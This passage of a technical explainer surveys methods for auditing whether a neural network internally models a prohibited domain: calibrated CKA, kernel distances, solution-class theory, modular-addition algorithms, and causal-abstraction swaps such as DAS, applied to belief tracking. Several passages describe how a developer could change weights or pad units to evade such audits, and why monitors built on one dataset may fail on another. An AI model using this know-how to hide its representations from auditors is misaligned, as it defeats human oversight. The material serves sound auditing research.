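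Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the chance level directly. The auditor shuffles the order of one network's inputs, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps 200 times. Let τ be the score that only 5 percent of these comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is

max[0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)].

If τ is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and anything up to 0.80 becomes 0.

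Searching for the best match also inflates the score. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer network with every layer of another gives 1,024 scores, and the highest will be above average even if the networks are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues handle this by also taking the maximum score in each shuffled comparison, using the same shuffled order for all the layers.

They applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the apparent trend towards convergence largely disappeared. The correlation remained about 0.85 for a measure of how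 many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two networks share. As capability increased, the networks became more similar in which inputs they placed close together, but there was little evidence that their overall geometry was converging.

The main limitation for an audit is that the shuffling simulates two networks with no relationship at all. Any two networks that process the same sentences will probably share something, such as a response to topic or length. A calibrated score above 0 rules out pure chance but not these ordinary similarities. With enough inputs, the innocent network with the unit *b* would still score about 0.8. The method also requires the inputs to be interchangeable, so an auditor who uses several passages from each document has to restrict the shuffling to preserve the grouping.

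### A distance instead of a ratio

No formula can remove the bias from CKA entirely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning no calculation from a sample that is correct on average whatever the true value is. They study a related distance that does have one when squared. If *K* and *K*′ are the centered tables, each divided by its number of units, the squared centered kernel distance (CKD) is

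CKD² = average of (*K*ᵢⱼ − *K*′ᵢⱼ)² over all pairs of inputs.

The unbiased version skips comparisons of an input or a unit with itself. Xiong and colleagues show that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/*M* + 1/*N*, where *M* is the number of inputs and *N* the number of units sampled. The rate doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, so estimating the distance on natural images is not fundamentally harder than on simple patterns. Unlike CKA, CKD also obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. An auditor can therefore place an audited network and several reference networks on a single map.

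Xiong and colleagues don't present CKD as a better measure of similarity, and they acknowledge that its sensitivity to overall scale may be undesirable. The toy network shows how much this matters:

| Network compared with the reference | Output depends on *f* | CKA | CKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, *c* = 0.1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Toy network, *c* = 1 | yes | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Toy network, *c* = 3 | yes | 0.11 | 4.53 |
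| Single unit holding *b* | no | 0.81 | 0.62 |

At *c* = 3, the toy network is further from the reference than a layer with no activity, which would be at a distance of 1. The auditor could scale both tables to the same size before comparing them, but the squared distance would then equal 2 − 2 × CKA, so the networks would rank exactly as they do under CKA.

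## When the same function forces the same representation, and when it does not

RSA and CKA can find a forbidden model only if it resembles the one in the reference network. An auditor could rely on that resemblance if all networks that compute the same function had to represent their inputs in much the same way. Some recent theorems show that a network's function barely constrains its hidden layer, while others show that a hard enough task determines it almost completely. These results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions, so an auditor needs to know which assumptions the audited network meets.

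### A change that the next layer undoes

In a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU, the first layer turns an input *x* into hidden activations *h* = *W*₁*x*, and the second turns these into the output *W*₂*h*. An engineer can replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, without changing the output. The hidden activations become *Qh*, just as the chess network held *Rh* instead of *h*. The inner product of the activations for inputs *i* and *j* then changes from *h*ᵢᵀ*h*ⱼ to *h*ᵢᵀ(*Q*ᵀ*Q*)*h*ⱼ. Unless *Q* is a rotation or a reflection, this can change RSA and CKA scores, as the scaling factor *c* did in the toy network.

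### Four classes of solution

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks of this form trained to minimise squared error. It derives formulas for all pairs of weight matrices that minimise this error, and distinguishes four overlapping classes of such pairs. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Table of inner products |
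|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost any |
| Least-squares | size of *W*₂*W*₁ | almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | size of the hidden activations plus size of *W*₂ | unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | size of *W*₁ plus size of *W*₂ | unique |

In the general and least-squares classes, the hidden layer must keep the information required to compute the output but is otherwise almost unconstrained. It can even carry input variation that is irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels it. The two minimum-norm classes leave out the irrelevant variation and fix the hidden activations up to a rotation or reflection, so the training data alone determine the table of inner products between hidden activations.

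Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. Each item's input is a random vector, and the output marks every branch that contains the item. They chose weights that solve the task but make the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, form a picture of an elephant. The inner products between these activations are highly structured, but the structure is unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar hidden activations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and chance resemblances between the input vectors.

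The toy network is a least-squares solution for every *c*, but it belongs to neither minimum-norm class, because setting *c* to 0 would shrink the weights without changing the output. At *c* = 0 its CKA with the reference network would be 1. An auditor still can't trust CKA for every minimum-norm network, because such a network represents everything its task requires, and a reference network that models only the prohibited domain will match just part of that. If the toy network had to output *a* as well as *f*, for example, the minimum weight-norm solution would represent both with equal strength, and CKA would return to 0.71.

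In another experiment, Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift randomly among the solutions to a task. RSA scores involving least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function, but scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant. A linear decoder trained on the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working, so an auditor can't assume that a probe fitted to one network will work on another with the same function.

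Even with linear regression, which can ignore irrelevant noise, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the class of solution and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions were the best predictors of networks that computed a different function, because they also carry input variation that is irrelevant to their own task.

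### What narrows the choice

Braun and colleagues proved that, for these linear networks, performing well on new data does not make a network more likely to have a representation that suits the task. Error on a second dataset depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁, which *Q* does not change, so that error cannot be predicted from the hidden layer's representation.

Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't help for the same reason. If random noise with variance σ² is added to every input value, the expected error is

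constant + (σ²/2) × size of *W*₂*W*₁.

Least-squares solutions minimise this, and their hidden layers can still draw elephants.

Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise and *P* training examples, the expected error is

constant + (size of the hidden activations + size of *W*₂) / 2*P*.

Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, because the hidden activations multiply any noise in the second layer's weights, and those weights multiply any noise in the first layer's. In the toy network, the weight leading out of the unit that holds *c* · *a* should be 0. If noise moves it to 0.1, the output is wrong by 0.1 × *c*, which at *c* = 10 is as large as the output.

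Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure of this kind, including training methods that favour small weights, could explain why networks and brains often end up with similar representations. They call it a bias, not a general principle. An auditor might reasonably expect this bias in a network trained in the ordinary way, but a developer who wanted to hide something could change the weights afterwards.

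### The same freedom in ReLU networks

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for networks with ReLU units, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and its hidden layer grouped the images by digit. They then adjusted the weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the network to classify every training image as before. The network's exact scores changed.

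They also changed the network in four ways that keep its outputs on the training data exactly the same: rescaling a unit and compensating in the next layer, adding units whose outgoing weights are zero, duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights, and altering the response to input directions that no training image uses. Such changes were enough to replace the digit structure in the similarity table with something unrelated to the task.

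Noise had similar effects to those in the linear case. Noise in the inputs harmed only the networks with altered responses to unused input directions. Noise in the weights harmed the rescaled networks and those with added units faster than the originals. Duplication did less damage because the noise in the copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the error on test images. An auditor could therefore look for a padded hidden layer by adding noise to a network's weights, but could not tell from low robustness what the padding hides.

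Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that a broad class of parameter changes that preserve a network's function can affect its representation only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. This lets them split the similarity table into an essential part and an auxiliary part. The auxiliary part can vary even in a network with no spare units, and it can vary more as units are added. On the toy network at *c* = 1, adding eight copies of the unit that holds *a* has the same effect on CKA as raising *c* to 3.

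### Why a hard task might force agreement

*Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, makes the opposing case. It is named for the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The paper distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant converts one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match except for scale. It proves that in ReLU networks, weak alignment at two successive layers forces strong alignment at the earlier layer for every unit the task uses.

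The proof rests on the crease that a ReLU unit makes where its incoming total crosses zero. Suppose one linear map converts network A's totals at a layer into network B's, and another does the same at the next layer. Neither map can flatten a crease, so every crease in A must coincide with one in B. Two units whose totals reach zero along the same boundary have proportional totals, which makes them the same unit up to scale. A unit counts as used only if the inputs fall on both sides of its crease and the next layer responds to it. If the task cannot be solved with fewer than *m* used units in a layer of *d* units, then

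share of matched units ≥ *m*/*d*.

A second theorem assumes only that the two networks agree at the final layer. If both networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates what other units compute, then they also agree at each earlier layer in turn, until all their units match. Randomly chosen weights would almost never produce an exception.

This is compatible with the elephant example because that network is linear, so *Q*⁻¹ directly undoes *Q*. In a ReLU network, the units come between the two matrices, and in general *Q*⁻¹ can undo *Q* only if *Q* just reorders the units and rescales them by positive factors. Most of the remaining freedom to change the representation without changing the function comes from unused and duplicated units, which the minimality condition excludes.

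Even if all the units match, duplicated or rescaled features can make raw RSA and CKA scores differ. Much like Theiss and colleagues, Yamins and Nayebi split the similarity table into a core that the task determines and a remainder that it doesn't. They prove that the remainder can dominate the raw score and describe ways to remove it before the comparison.

In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a set of activations passed from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that weak alignment spreads backwards through this stream but that its individual coordinates need not match. The units that must match are inside the layers. An auditor who compares two language models coordinate by coordinate in the residual stream may therefore find no match even if both contain the same model of the domain.

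### Would an audited network meet the conditions?

The theorems concern two networks whose final layers agree up to a linear map. An auditor's reference network usually has a different task from the audited one. It might predict what readers believe, while the audited network designs bridges or writes text. The theory does not imply that their representations should match, so a failure to match would be weak evidence that the audited network does not represent the domain.

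The bound also covers only how many units must match, not which ones. If a task requires 900 of a layer's 1,000 units, up to 100 may have no counterpart in the other network, and a model of a narrow domain could fit in those 100. Yamins and Nayebi think that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high in real networks, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the extra units are useful. They don't measure the ratio, and they note that this would take experiments such as removing units or narrowing layers and retraining.

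Real networks agree only approximately, and small errors can grow. In the approximate version of the backward theorem,

share of matched units ≥ 1 − *e*² · Π*L*² / [(1 − θ)² · *d*].

Here *e* is the mismatch at the final layer, *L* is the factor by which a mismatch can grow at each step back, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how closely two units must agree to count as matched. The symbol Π means that the squared factors are multiplied together. If *L* were 2 at each of ten steps, the product would be about one million, and the bound would guarantee nothing unless the final layers agreed almost perfectly. Yamins and Nayebi leave the values of *L* for real designs to future work.

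Minimality is the hardest condition to assume in an audit, because a developer can break it without changing the network's outputs, for example by adding units whose outgoing weights are zero. An auditor can find and delete those units, but units with small outgoing weights that cancel one another would be harder to spot.

Ordinary training often leads to a single solution. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, starting from different random weights at four scales. One task was to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. All 40 networks solved it the same way, and linear regression could predict each network's activations very well from another's. Qian and Pehlevan then trained a network with a penalty on that kind of resemblance. It still did the task, but with oscillating activity instead of the steady states that the others used to store the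 running total. A linear probe could no longer reliably read from its activations which signal the cue had selected, although a nonlinear probe could.

The ordinary and penalised networks were not functionally identical. The ordinary ones usually performed better under the training conditions, while the penalised ones sometimes did better with heavy noise. Still, adding a penalty to the training objective was enough to produce a different solution, which suggests that honestly trained networks reach similar solutions partly because of how people train them.

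### Two ways to add numbers on a circle

Modular addition is a good test of whether two networks can do the same job with different algorithms. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of them represented each number *a* as the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) on a circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/59, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie.

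In the algorithm that they call the clock, which earlier researchers had identified, the network adds the two angles to get the point (cos *w*(*a* + *b*), sin *w*(*a* + *b*)). This requires multiplying coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*, which a transformer's attention can do. The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is highest for the correct sum.

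In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)),

so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The next layer doubles the angle, and the score becomes

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

Because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, the doubling needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this step by running the layer on every possible input rather than by explaining how its units carry it out.

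The pizza method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. One pizza network was 32.8 percent accurate when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles and 91.4 percent accurate when they kept three.

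Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart partly by how much the score of the correct answer depended on *a* − *b*. On a scale where 0 means the score depends only on *a* − *b*, a network with constant attention scored 0.17 and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. When they blended the two kinds of attention, networks switched from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. But most of their networks did not clearly fit either description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, met their standard for circular representations. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the researchers left for later study.

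Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a unit tuned to one frequency still responds to a limited set of possible answers, spaced regularly around the circle. Units tuned to other frequencies respond to other sets, and only the correct answer is in every set. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks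 they trained followed that pattern. In most settings, replacing the units' incoming totals with fitted waves also preserved the network's accuracy.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the representations in hundreds of trained networks. For units that share a frequency, the first layer after attention held almost the same filled disc of midpoints in "clock" and "pizza" networks, including the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. The textbook clock, in which the sums already lie on a circle at that layer, did not appear. A simpler design that receives the two numbers side by side learned a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the two angles separate. A linear map turns the torus into the disc, and the paper suggests that networks may always learn either one universal shape or a linear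 projection of it. The evidence so far comes only from modular addition.

The formulas show how CKA would judge these cases over all 3,481 pairs of inputs:

| Representations compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Textbook clock's sums and pizza's midpoints, same frequency | 0 |
| Textbook clock's sums and pizza's points after doubling, same frequency | 0.81 |
| Torus and disc, same frequency | 0.71 |
| Two discs with different frequencies | 0 |

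The score of 0 for two discs is the most troubling for an auditor, because both networks follow the same procedure. Linear regression also fails, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi don't apply here, because the networks give the same answers but their scores for the candidate answers are not linearly related. Multiplying every input by a suitable constant modulo 59 turns one frequency into the other, and McCracken and colleagues use this method to compare units. An auditor who relabelled one network's inputs like this would find a match, but only someone who already suspected the algorithm would know to try it.

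The clock and the pizza count as one algorithm if they are described abstractly enough. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. A rule against modelling modular sums would forbid both, so the more abstract description suits an auditor better.

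## Causal abstraction: testing a hypothesised algorithm by swapping internal states

Matching the modular-addition networks depended on first guessing their algorithm. Causal abstraction is a general way to test such a guess. The auditor writes down an algorithm the network might be running, predicts how the output should change if one internal state changed, makes that change, and compares the result with the prediction.

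Suppose an auditor suspects that a language model represents what a reader believes about a bridge. The suspected algorithm is a small causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables determine which others. The passage determines a variable *V*, whether the reader believes the bridge is safe, and *V* determines the reader's route. The auditor picks a base passage, in which the reader learns that the bridge is safe, and a source passage, in which the reader learns that it is unsafe. The auditor runs the model on the source passage and copies the part of its activations that might hold *V*. The auditor then runs the model on the base passage and replaces the corresponding activations with the copy. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now predict a detour, even though its input still describes a safe bridge.

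### From the graph to a score

To pair the graph with the network, the auditor needs an alignment map, an invertible function φ that re-expresses a layer's activations *h* as new coordinates φ(*h*). The auditor assigns one block of coordinates, *u*, to the variable *V* and leaves the rest, *r*, alone. The interchange intervention is then

new activations = φ⁻¹(*u* from the source, *r* from the base).

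In the simplest case φ changes nothing and *u* is a group of units. Let *N*(*b*, *s*) be the network's output on base input *b* after it receives *u* from source input *s*. Let *A*(*b*, *s*) be the algorithm's output on *b* when *V* takes the value it has on *s*. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of correct predictions:

IIA = number of pairs with *N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*) / number of pairs tested.

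The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree for every input and every intervention. Real networks rarely meet that standard, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses IIA as a graded version of it. In practice, auditors insert only states that the network reaches on some actual input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) builds this restriction into its definition.

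### The swap on the toy network

The toy network's first hidden unit holds *c* · *a*, its second holds the forbidden *f*, and its output copies *f*. The hypothesised graph has one variable, *V* = *f*, which determines the output. The auditor pairs *V* with the second unit. After a swap, the hidden layer holds the base input's *c* · *a* and the source input's *f*, so the network outputs the source's *f*. This matches the graph's prediction for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs and every value of *c*.

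A second network has the same hidden layer but outputs only *a*. Swapping the second unit doesn't change this network's output, which is still the base input's *a*, while the graph predicts the source's *f*. The output and the prediction agree on 8 of the 16 pairs, no better than guessing.

| *c* | RSA score, both networks | CKA, both networks | IIA if the output reads *f* | IIA if the output reads *a* |
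|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.41 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.5 |

RSA and CKA can't distinguish the two networks, because both scores depend only on the hidden layer.

The swap can distinguish the networks even on badly chosen inputs. If *a* equals *f* in every audit input, the two networks give identical outputs, and RSA and CKA are 1 for both. But swapping the second unit produces combinations of *a* and *f* that no audit input contains, and IIA is again 1 for one network and 0.5 for the other. However, an auditor who paired *V* with the first unit would get an IIA of 1 on the same inputs from the network that ignores *f*, and would need inputs on which *a* and *f* differ to find the mistake.

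The choice of pairs also affects the score. Suppose a network held two copies of *f* and its output read only one. Swapping the other copy would change nothing, but the algorithm's prediction would still be correct on the half of pairs in which both inputs have the same *f*. If the auditor kept only pairs on which the algorithm predicts a changed output, IIA would fall from 0.5 to 0. Swapping the whole layer does not test the algorithm in a layered network, because everything downstream is then computed from the source input and any network that does the task passes.

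### Variables spread across units

No swap of individual units can isolate a variable that is spread over many of them. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

*h*₁ = *x*₁ cos 20° − *x*₂ sin 20°, *h*₂ = *x*₁ sin 20° + *x*₂ cos 20°.

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose the auditor pairs the first input with the first unit, and uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The swap should change the first input to 1 and the answer to "true". Instead, the network adds 0.60 and 0.94 and answers "false" because the sum is below 1.8. If the auditor rotates the layer back by 20 degrees before each swap, the coordinates equal the original inputs and every prediction is correct.

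The wrong alignment fails on only one of the 16 ordered pairs, so its IIA is 0.94. But a network that always answered "false" would score 0.75, because the algorithm predicts "false" for 12 of the pairs. An auditor can learn little from an IIA without knowing what a useless alignment would score on the same pairs.

### Distributed alignment search

The auditor could find the 20-degree rotation by hand because the network had two units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks. The auditor supplies the network, the algorithm, a layer to test, and the number of dimensions *k* to allot to each variable. For a single variable, DAS then works as follows:

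1. Draw a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input with *V* set to its value on the source input. The result, *y*, is the output the network should give after the swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs and record the chosen layer.
4. Swap *k* rotated coordinates and let the later layers finish the computation.
5. Adjust the rotation to make *y* more probable, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
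6. Repeat over many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that the search has not used.

If the matrix *R* has *k* columns of length 1 at right angles to one another, the swap in the fourth step is

new *h* = *h*(*b*) + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*(*s*) − *R*ᵀ*h*(*b*)).

Here *R*ᵀ*h* reads off the *k* coordinates, so the formula takes out the base's values and puts in the source's. On the toy network, the right *R* is the single column (0, 1). The loss that the search minimises is

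loss = −Σ log *p*(*y* | base input, after the swap),

where *p* is the probability the network gives to the predicted output. For an algorithm with several variables, the auditor gives each its own block of coordinates and can fill the blocks from different source inputs.

The map is deliberately limited to rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

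### Are the two pairs alike?

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a puzzle from psychology. The input is four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the answer is "true" if the two pairs match in kind, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones:

answer = ((*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*)).

So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object was a random list of numbers. The researchers trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1.92 million examples, and it then had 100% accuracy on objects that were not in the training data.

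The natural algorithm checks whether the left pair is equal and whether the right pair is equal, then compares the two results. If the base is (A, A, B, C), the left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the answer is "false". Swapping in the left result from the source (D, E, F, F) makes both results "unequal", so the network should switch to "true" even though the objects in the base have not changed.

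The researchers ran DAS with 640,000 training examples for each of three hypothesised algorithms. The first had variables for both equalities, the second had a variable only for the left equality, and the third had a variable that held a copy of the first object, with all comparisons made in the last step. All three solve the puzzle. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable. The last column gives the IIA for the best alignment that used unrotated units.

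| Hypothesised variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, no rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Chance is 0.50. An auditor who examined only individual units would have seen weak evidence for the natural algorithm, and one who tested only the third layer would have seen none. The 0.90 for the left equality is consistent with the first hypothesis, because a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. In a network with 32 units per layer, both hypotheses reached 0.99.

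Geiger and colleagues calculated these figures on the training pairs and reported the best of three runs. Using the training pairs matters little here, since a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters and could hardly memorise 640,000 examples. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with held-out pairs and also found that the IIA of linear maps dropped sharply in the third layer. A full rotation of a layer of 4,000 units has about 8 million free parameters, so an auditor who skipped the held-out test could easily be misled by overfitting.

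### A variable or its ingredients

Even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what the swapped coordinates contain. Geiger and colleagues ran a second experiment on BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed by one word, as in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". DAS found coordinates in the ninth layer that seemed to hold the relation between the two words (whether the first implies the second), with an IIA of 1.00. The researchers then applied a second rotation within those coordinates and found that half of the resulting coordinates could carry the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. BERT apparently stored the identities of both words there, and later layers computed the relation. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of 0.51, so its coordinates for "left pair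 equal" did not contain the first object in a form the search could swap.

The BERT figures are weaker evidence than those for the equality network. They also come from training pairs, and a rotation of BERT's 768 coordinates has nearly 300,000 free parameters, fitted to 10,000 training examples.

This second search is directly relevant to forbidden models that use other variables. If a lending network held postcode and first name separately in the same layer, swapping both together could have the effect predicted by the hypothesis "this is race". The auditor would have found a structure that does the forbidden job, but would be wrong to report that the network had computed race at that layer.

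### Months on a circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS on a case where the shape of a representation suggests the wrong algorithm. Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as points on a circle, which suggests that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by rotating around that circle, much as the clock algorithm does.

The researchers searched the activations at the last token of the question. Swapping the starting month gave an IIA near 100 percent just before the feed-forward part of layer 18 and about 80 points lower just after it, which suggests that the model had by then combined the month with the number to be added. They then copied states between tasks. A state from the prompt "6+8=", inserted into a question about months, should produce February if the model treats August as 8 and reduces 14 to a month afterwards.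 Such swaps worked about as often as the model answers questions about months correctly. In the other direction, a state from "six months after August" made the model answer addition prompts with 14 (or, oddly, 114). These swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases and never gave a month.

The model therefore adds in ordinary decimal numbers, then converts the sum to a month. Comparing shapes would have suggested the circle, which the researchers could not reliably find at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

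### How a language model tracks what characters believe

Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal would forbid models of human psychology, and beliefs are a central part of psychology. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested a complete algorithm for a small part of this domain. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob or Carla believes a container holds, and must answer "unknown" if the character could not have seen it being filled.

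They chose models that do this well. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95 percent of questions correctly when the stories did not mention who could see whom, and 92 percent when they did. The much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 35 and 9 percent correctly.

The hypothesised algorithm for the simpler stories has five steps:

1. Number the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, so that Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first".
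2. Store with each drink the numbers of its character and container.
3. When a question arrives, look up the numbers of the character and container it mentions.
4. Find the drink whose stored numbers match, and fetch that drink's own number.
5. Use this number to fetch the name of the drink.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks because the model stores a reference to an earlier token and later uses it to retrieve the information at that token.

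Another experiment separates the last two steps. In the original story, Carla believes the cup contains coffee, the second drink mentioned. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so that the answer to the same question is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the first. If those activations held the name of the answer, the output should become "tea". If they held only its position, "first", the output should become "beer", the first drink in the original story and the right answer in neither. Copying any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", which few rival explanations would predict. Copying layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases tested.

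Similar swaps located the other parts of the algorithm:

| What the swap changed | Tokens affected | Layers at which the prediction held |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of the characters and containers | The characters and containers | 20–34 |
| Numbers stored with each drink | The drinks | 33–38 |
| Number of the answer | The last token | 34–52 |
| Name of the answer | The last token | after 56 |

For the first row, the researchers had to hold the drink tokens fixed. The algorithm predicts that otherwise the new numbers would reach both the stored copy and the copy used for the lookup, so the two would still match and the answer would not change. The swap did fail when the researchers left the drink tokens free.

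The model needs a further lookback for stories that state who can see whom. The researchers started with a story in which a character could not see the other's actions, and replaced the internal states for the visibility sentence with those from a story in which the character could. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink when they copied layers 10 to 23. Copying only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31, and copying both sets of tokens worked from layer 10 onwards. They infer that the model connects the two sets between layers 24 and 31. Exactly what it retrieves is less certain, because this can't be determined from stories with two characters.

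The researchers swapped entire activation vectors at a token rather than using DAS, then narrowed the swap to a learned selection of directions. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and preliminary evidence of it in Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. However, the directions that carried the information on BigToM differed significantly from those in the original stories. An auditor could not have used directions found with one set of stories to monitor the model on another.

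### Is it a model of beliefs?

The model records who handled what and works out the answer when it is asked a question. None of the algorithm's variables is itself a belief. Two later studies are relevant to whether an auditor should call this algorithm a model of human psychology.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used DAS to find a few dimensions at the colour token that, when swapped, changed the model's answer about Anna's belief. Swapping the same dimensions changed its answer about reality almost as much (87 to 95 percent, in three families of models). A different set of dimensions, at the end of the question, determined whether the model reported Anna's belief or the real colour. Swapping these switched the answer from one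 to the other in every test case, without carrying over the colour from the source sentence.

To check that the model normally relies on these dimensions, and that the swap had not worked through a direction the model otherwise leaves unused, the researchers deleted them during normal processing. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96 percent to 0, while deleting random dimensions had almost no effect. A linear probe on the colour's token classified sentences as being about belief or reality with perfect accuracy, but the dimensions that controlled the answer at that token didn't separate the two. An auditor who ran swaps only at that token would have concluded that the model does not distinguish beliefs from facts.

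Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested whether the mechanism for tracking outdated beliefs is specific to minds. They compared stories about outdated beliefs with stories about outdated photographs and with Python programs in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 1,920 attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each head, they measured how much swapping its activations shifted the answer. The heads that mattered for beliefs were largely the ones that mattered for code (a correlation of 0.87) and photographs (0.76). They then added the activation difference between outdated and current photographs to 22 of these heads. This changed the answers about beliefs slightly more than adding the corresponding difference from the belief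 stories did.

Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional circuits specific to beliefs, and they used only simple stories. On such stories, the mechanism does the job that a model of beliefs would do, so a rule about functionally equivalent structures would cover it. A developer who removed it to comply would probably also damage the model's ability to follow a program. It may therefore be hard to ban modelling minds without also banning the tracking of anything that can go out of date.

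### What the auditor has to supply

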